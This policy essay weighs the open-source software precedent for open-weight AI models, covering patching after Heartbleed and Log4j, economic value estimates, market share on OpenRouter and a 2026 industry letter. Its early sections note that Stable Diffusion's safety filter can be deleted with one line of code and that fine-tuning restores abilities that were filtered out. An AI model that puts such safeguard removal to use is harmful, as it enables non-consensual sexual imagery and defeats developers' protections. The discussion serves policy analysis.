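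Some servers also needed new encryption keys and security certificates, because attackers might already have copied the old keys. Only 10 percent of the sites that were still vulnerable after two days replaced their certificates within the next month. Of those, 14 percent kept the old key, which made the replacement useless. Even so, everyone knew what the fix was, and installing it prevented further theft through the same flaw.

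One example of a harmful ability in a model is that Stable Diffusion can make sexual images of real people without their consent. Researchers and police can discover the problem fairly easily from the images. The model's code came with a safety filter, but the filter is a separate step added after the model and does not change the weights. Seger and colleagues report that a user can remove it by deleting a single line of code.

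A more thorough fix would change what the model has learned. CISA suggests that developers filter the training data of widely distributed models so that the models never acquire certain abilities. This can help with the next model, but people can keep using the old one. They can also try to teach the new model what its developer left out. NTIA notes that fine-tuning a model to make such images requires only a set of pictures.

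Filtering the training data is still better than adding a removable filter. Seger and colleagues point out that adding a dangerous ability to a model takes suitable data, computing power and technical skill, whereas removing a filter may take almost none of these. Filtering the data should therefore give the most protection where the missing knowledge is scarce, as with some details of weapons, and the least for sexual images, which are easy to collect.

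Developers have had less success making a model refuse to use an ability it already has. In 2023 Seger and colleagues wrote that no method reliably stopped people from removing safeguards after a release. A year later NTIA thought that weakening a model's dangerous knowledge before release might work, but found little evidence on which safeguards were effective. OpenAI still assumed in August 2025 that attackers could defeat the safeguards on gpt-oss.

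### Copies that nobody can recall

Seger and colleagues also object that a developer cannot undo the publication of a model. The developer can release a safer version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

Open-source software, like open-weight models, cannot be recalled once it is released. The Log4j developers had no list of the organizations that used their component, and many of those organizations did not know they had it. One federal department spent 33,000 hours protecting its networks from the Log4j vulnerability, and the Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. People still use open-source software despite this problem, so the inability to recall open models cannot by itself justify restricting them.

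Old copies of software and old AI models stay in use for different reasons. A company running an outdated copy of Log4j usually doesn't know it is there or hasn't had time to update it, so a warning can help. A person who uses an old image model to abuse someone has chosen it because it lacks the newer protections.

### Whether the user wants the flaw fixed

CISA separates harms that the person or organization running a model wants to prevent from those they intend to cause. For example, a power company that deploys a model with a security hole wants to close the hole, while a criminal who uses a model to write malware intends the harm. NTIA draws the same distinction and expects the unwanted harms to be easier to prevent.

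For those harms, the software record is a reasonable guide. Outsiders can report a weakness, the developer can publish a better version, and responsible users have a reason to install it. The repair may be slower and less certain than a software patch, but everyone involved wants it to succeed. Deliberate misuse is different because, as Seger and colleagues argue, malicious users have an incentive to refuse safety improvements. A published study of a model's safeguards may even help these users by explaining how to defeat those safeguards.

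CISA responds by citing the history of attack tools such as Metasploit, a free collection of software for breaking into computers that security teams use to test their own defences. The agency reports a general consensus among security specialists that publishing such tools helps defenders more than attackers, many of whom would obtain them anyway. This is the closest precedent for open models capable of hacking. But CISA gives no measurements to support the consensus, and the claim that many attackers would obtain the tools anyway is a claim about marginal risk, which needs checking for each new model.

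Metasploit helps defenders because it reveals flaws in their systems that they can then repair. An AI model that finds software flaws can help in the same way if defenders act before attackers do. The precedent is much weaker for other misuses. A person whose face appears in a fabricated sexual image has no system to patch. The equivalent of a patch for a new pathogen might be a vaccine, which takes far longer to make and distribute than a software patch.

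Defenders can still act outside the model. CISA recommends supporting the victims of image abuse and building software that resists the most common attacks, whichever tool the attacker uses. This work falls largely on people who had no say in the model's release, and it succeeds only if they can keep up.

Æva Black, who formerly led CISA's work on open-source software, told CyberScoop that language models able to find and exploit software flaws had caused a "global crisis" in managing those flaws. Black still expects open-source software to remain the safest basis for large public systems when people maintain it together and use it responsibly. According to Help Net Security, CISA's 2026 guide says AI is speeding up both the discovery of flaws and the writing of patches. The guide advises organizations to automate patch installation where they can. Installation was the step that took longest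 after Heartbleed.

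## Open-source software's economic record and how far it applies

Supporters of open weights also draw an economic argument from the history of open-source software. NTIA wrote that the open sharing of code "has added trillions to the global economy". It cited *The Value of Open Source Software*, a January 2024 Harvard Business School working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou. The Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, sponsored the research.

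### From $4 billion to $9 trillion

Most open-source software is free, so economists can't value it by multiplying a price by the quantity sold. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou instead estimated the cost of replacing it. According to The Decoder's report on the study, they used one dataset of open-source code inside companies' products and another of code on companies' websites. They calculated the labour needed to write each package from its size, using a standard formula, COCOMO II. By this method, writing all the widely used packages once would cost about $4.15 billion.

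They then multiplied the cost of each package by the number of companies that use it. A package that would cost $1 million to write and is used by 5,000 companies adds $1 million to the first total and $5 billion to the second. The second total is $8.8 trillion, more than 2,000 times the first. The Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion for this total. Companies spent about $3.4 trillion on software in 2020, so the researchers concluded that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much without open source.

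Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, objects that most companies would buy the software rather than write their own copies. The working paper estimates the value in that case in an appendix. If a single firm rebuilt the code and sold it, the value would be $177 million, about 50,000 times less than the headline figure, and companies' total spending on software would hardly change. But $177 million looks too low, because the seller would have to recover the $4.15 billion that the code cost to write.

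The $8.8 trillion therefore measures the duplicated work that companies avoid by sharing code. It can't establish how much poorer the world would be without open source, because companies would not only write their own replacements but also buy software, share it privately or do without. NTIA presents this hypothetical saving as actual growth when it uses the word "added".

The researchers also left operating systems out of the figure, and Villa (2024), in *Eight triiiiiilllion dollars*, thinks they missed web browsers too. Villa's company, Tidelift, planned to use the number "liberally" when the federal government asked for information. Villa wrote this on February 1, 2024, the same month NTIA requested comments on open models.

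### Growth and inequality

*Estimating the GDP effect of Open Source Software* (Blind and Schubert, 2023) compares GDP with open-source activity in 32 countries from 2000 to 2018. It measures that activity by commits, which are recorded changes to code, on the hosting site GitHub. After controlling for each country's capital, employment, research spending and patents, it finds that a country's GDP was about 0.5 percent higher when commits from the rest of the world rose by 10 percent, but about 0.3 percent lower when its own commits rose by the same amount. Blind and Schubert explain the second result by saying that the contributing country pays for work that everyone can use.

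Combining the two effects, they estimate that the average country's GDP would be 2.2 percent lower in the long run if nobody contributed to open source. This extrapolates far beyond the data, because no country in the study faced a world without open source. Commits are also a rough measure, since they include code that nobody uses. If the estimate held for a world economy of roughly $100 trillion, the loss would be about $2 trillion a year. NTIA's "trillions" may therefore be about right, although the paper it cited supports the claim only weakly.

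NTIA cited Blind and Schubert for a different point, that open source may increase global inequality, but their study did not measure inequality. They found that a country's own contributions lower its GDP if it is small and raise it if it is large, while the shared pool of code leaves every country better off on balance. Large countries may gain more, but the study gives no reason to think that small ones become poorer.

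### Competition and entrenchment

NTIA quoted two opposing views of this history. Staff of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, expected open weights to bring the benefits that open-source software had brought, including "greater innovation", more competition and lower costs. The researchers Widder, West and Whittaker argue that large technology companies came to embrace open source as a way to "entrench dominance". These companies benefit from unpaid contributions and set the standards that other developers follow.

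PyTorch and TensorFlow, a similar free tool, illustrate the second argument. Facebook released PyTorch, Google released TensorFlow, and universities and other companies adopted both. An analyst at the Brookings Institution, whom NTIA quotes in a note, argued that this gave the two companies free research and a supply of engineers trained on their systems.

Free software can make it cheap to start a company and still leave the most expensive parts of the industry to a few large firms. NTIA expected open weights to work the same way, increasing competition among companies that build products with them but doing little to change who could afford to train the most advanced models. It warned that many open models could make the industry look more competitive than it was if a few companies still controlled most of the computing power and expertise.

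### Where models differ from code

A programmer with a laptop can repair a flaw in OpenSSL, but training a leading AI model takes far more money. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, cost about $100 million to train. In 2024 Meta expected to own AI chips worth about $7 billion, while the federal plan for a shared research computing facility had a proposed budget of $2.6 billion over six years.

Open-source software also depends on fewer people than is commonly assumed. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou attributed 96 percent of the $8.8 trillion to 5 percent of developers, about 3,000 people. If one of them stops, another programmer can take over the code. Volunteers can likewise keep using a company's last open model after it stops publishing them, but they can't afford to train a successor.

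This makes companies' reasons for publishing important. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimated from Hugging Face's data that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its short-term cost to developers, and they conclude that developers publish mainly for longer-term reasons. Civil rights groups had told NTIA that a large company might abandon openness once it had gained enough from it. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, adds that Chinese developers may be supported by state subsidies and may also have benefited from closed developers' spending, by training on the outputs of closed models to copy them. If so, the low price of open models doesn't reflect their full cost.

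Improvements also spread differently in open-source software and open models. An outsider can send a correction to a software project, and every user gets it in the next version. A company that fine-tunes an open model ends up with a separate model. Techniques for merging models exist, but the original developer can't review the changes line by line as it could with code, and its next release may come from a new training run. Methods are easier to pass back to the developer than modified weights. NTIA, for example, expected developers to benefit when outsiders found ways to run their models more efficiently.

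Weights without the training data and code are more like a finished program than like source code, because users can run the model but can't rebuild it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires more than weights for a model to count as open source. Still, open weights give users more control than a finished program does, because fine-tuning lets them change the model's behaviour without the original materials. Nagle and Yue (2025) argue in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that open weights also put pressure on prices, even when the developer keeps everything else secret, because anyone can use them without paying for a licence.

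NTIA also quoted academics who noted that open developers usually lack the records of conversations and complaints that closed developers use to improve their models. Open-source maintainers rarely see such records either, but their users can report a bug and often identify the faulty code. An open developer that sells access to its own model, as DeepSeek does, can learn from its customers, but not from people who run the model elsewhere.

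All four differences weaken the idea that a community will build and improve open models as it did Linux. They do much less to weaken the argument that open models help the companies that use them. A start-up that adapts an existing model avoids the cost of training one. It can also move to another cloud provider without rebuilding its product, and no supplier can cut off its access. The economic case therefore depends mostly on whether companies use open models and save money.

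### Prices and use in 2025 and 2026

Nagle, one of the researchers behind the $8.8 trillion estimate, tested this with Yue on data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of open and closed models. The data covered May to September 2025 and just under 1 percent of the market. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies charge by, while open models cost $0.23. One reason is competition between hosts. DeepSeek-V3 was available from 16 providers, but only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5.

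Customers still preferred closed models, which accounted for about 80 percent of tokens and 96 percent of revenue. Open models scored about 90 percent as well on a test of advanced science. Nagle and Yue found that open models received 63 to 88 percent less use than comparable closed ones after adjusting for price and test scores.

They then estimated what customers would have saved by switching whenever an open model was both cheaper and better on a benchmark. Extrapolated to the whole market, the saving was about $24.8 billion for 2025. Some of this saving may not be real. A company may pay more for a closed model because it is more reliable in ways that benchmarks don't measure, because its supplier accepts legal responsibility, or because switching would mean rewriting the company's instructions to the model.

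Nagle and Yue also estimated that users of open models would have paid between $350 million and $1.23 billion more a year if those models had not existed and they had bought the cheapest closed model of at least equal quality. This is the nearest equivalent to the $8.8 trillion estimate for software, and it allows for Whitacre's point that people might buy a substitute. It omits models that people run on their own machines, fine-tuned models, and anything other developers learn from published weights. Even so, it suggests that in 2025 open models were worth far less to their users than supporters of the software analogy might expect.

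Their use on OpenRouter has grown sharply since then. The investor Tunguz found that open models had overtaken closed ones there by June 2026. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, found that Chinese open models alone accounted for more than half of all use on the platform. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* gives earlier figures from a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. These are also shares of OpenRouter's traffic, not of global usage as the headline states.

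| Period | Models | Share on OpenRouter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Chinese open | 1.2% of tokens | ARY News |
| 2025, at its highest | Chinese open | Nearly 30% of tokens | ARY News |
| May–September 2025 | All open | 21% of tokens, 4% of revenue | Nagle and Yue |
| June 2026 | All open | 69% of tokens from models identified by name | Tunguz |
| July 2026 | Chinese open | Over 50% of use | Asplund |

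OpenRouter attracts customers who like to compare and switch models. Its data leave out the direct contracts that many large companies have with closed developers, and the use of open models on private machines. Open models' share of tokens also overstates their share of spending, because they are so cheap. Asplund found that OpenRouter's own income per token fell by about 60 percent as Chinese models spread. The figures are stronger evidence of a move to open models among price-conscious developers than across the whole market.

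Data on downloads are more limited. BestHub's *Chinese LLMs Surge Ahead*, a web article that credits Stanford's AI institute, puts Chinese models at 17.1 percent of downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, and American models at 15.8 percent. One download may serve thousands of people or nobody, so such a small difference reveals little about use.

The record so far supports the Federal Trade Commission staff on prices and choice. Leadership among open models has also changed hands often. In Tunguz's account, DeepSeek gave way to MiniMax and Moonshot's Kimi models, and later to models from companies including Alibaba and Tencent. Such turnover would be unlikely if a single American company had used open weights to entrench itself. But every heavily used model in Nagle and Yue's data came from a company rather than a university, a non-profit or a group of volunteers. The newsletter Interconnects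 predicts that the leading closed developers will become an oligopoly like today's cloud providers, while open models will create more total value, spread across many firms. That would be much as NTIA expected.

### The industry letter of July 2026

The technology industry put the economic case to Washington in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter dated July 24. A week earlier, Moonshot had released Kimi K3, an open model that it said rivalled the best American ones. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, reported that the release had led policymakers to consider a crackdown on Chinese AI. The signatories did not mention China or Moonshot.

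Nvidia's copy of the letter has 25 signatories. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports 235 by August 2, and the list later grew to about 270. Most signatories have an obvious commercial interest in open models.

| Commercial interest | Examples |
|---|---|
| Selling the chips, servers or cloud services that models run on | Nvidia, Dell, Microsoft, Amazon |
| Developing open models | Meta, Mistral, Black Forest Labs |
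| Hosting or supporting open projects | Hugging Face, Linux Foundation |
| Building products that use AI models | Box, ServiceNow, Replit |
| Investing in start-ups that use them | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator |

OpenAI and Google joined within days, although they sell mostly closed models. Their support is somewhat more informative than Nvidia's, but both also publish some open models, and signing a letter requires little of them. Anthropic, which did not sign, also has a commercial interest because it sells closed models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that a company's position on open weights often follows from how it makes money.

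The signatories argue that open-source software gave American companies a shared foundation, and that open weights can do the same by lowering costs and freeing customers from dependence on one supplier. They offer no figures or studies to support this. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but don't estimate their size.

The signatories want the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power and to invest in shared datasets and testing tools. Open-source software spread without much direct government subsidy, so by making these requests they effectively concede that open models are harder for outsiders to build than open-source software. They also oppose broad limits on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, because such limits would make it harder for smaller developers to catch up cheaply.

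The letter is most useful as evidence because of the range of businesses that signed it. Later signatories include Uber, Siemens, Spotify and Comcast, which mainly buy AI rather than sell it. Their support suggests that companies outside the AI industry expect to benefit from open models, but it can't show how much they would lose if only the most dangerous ones were restricted.
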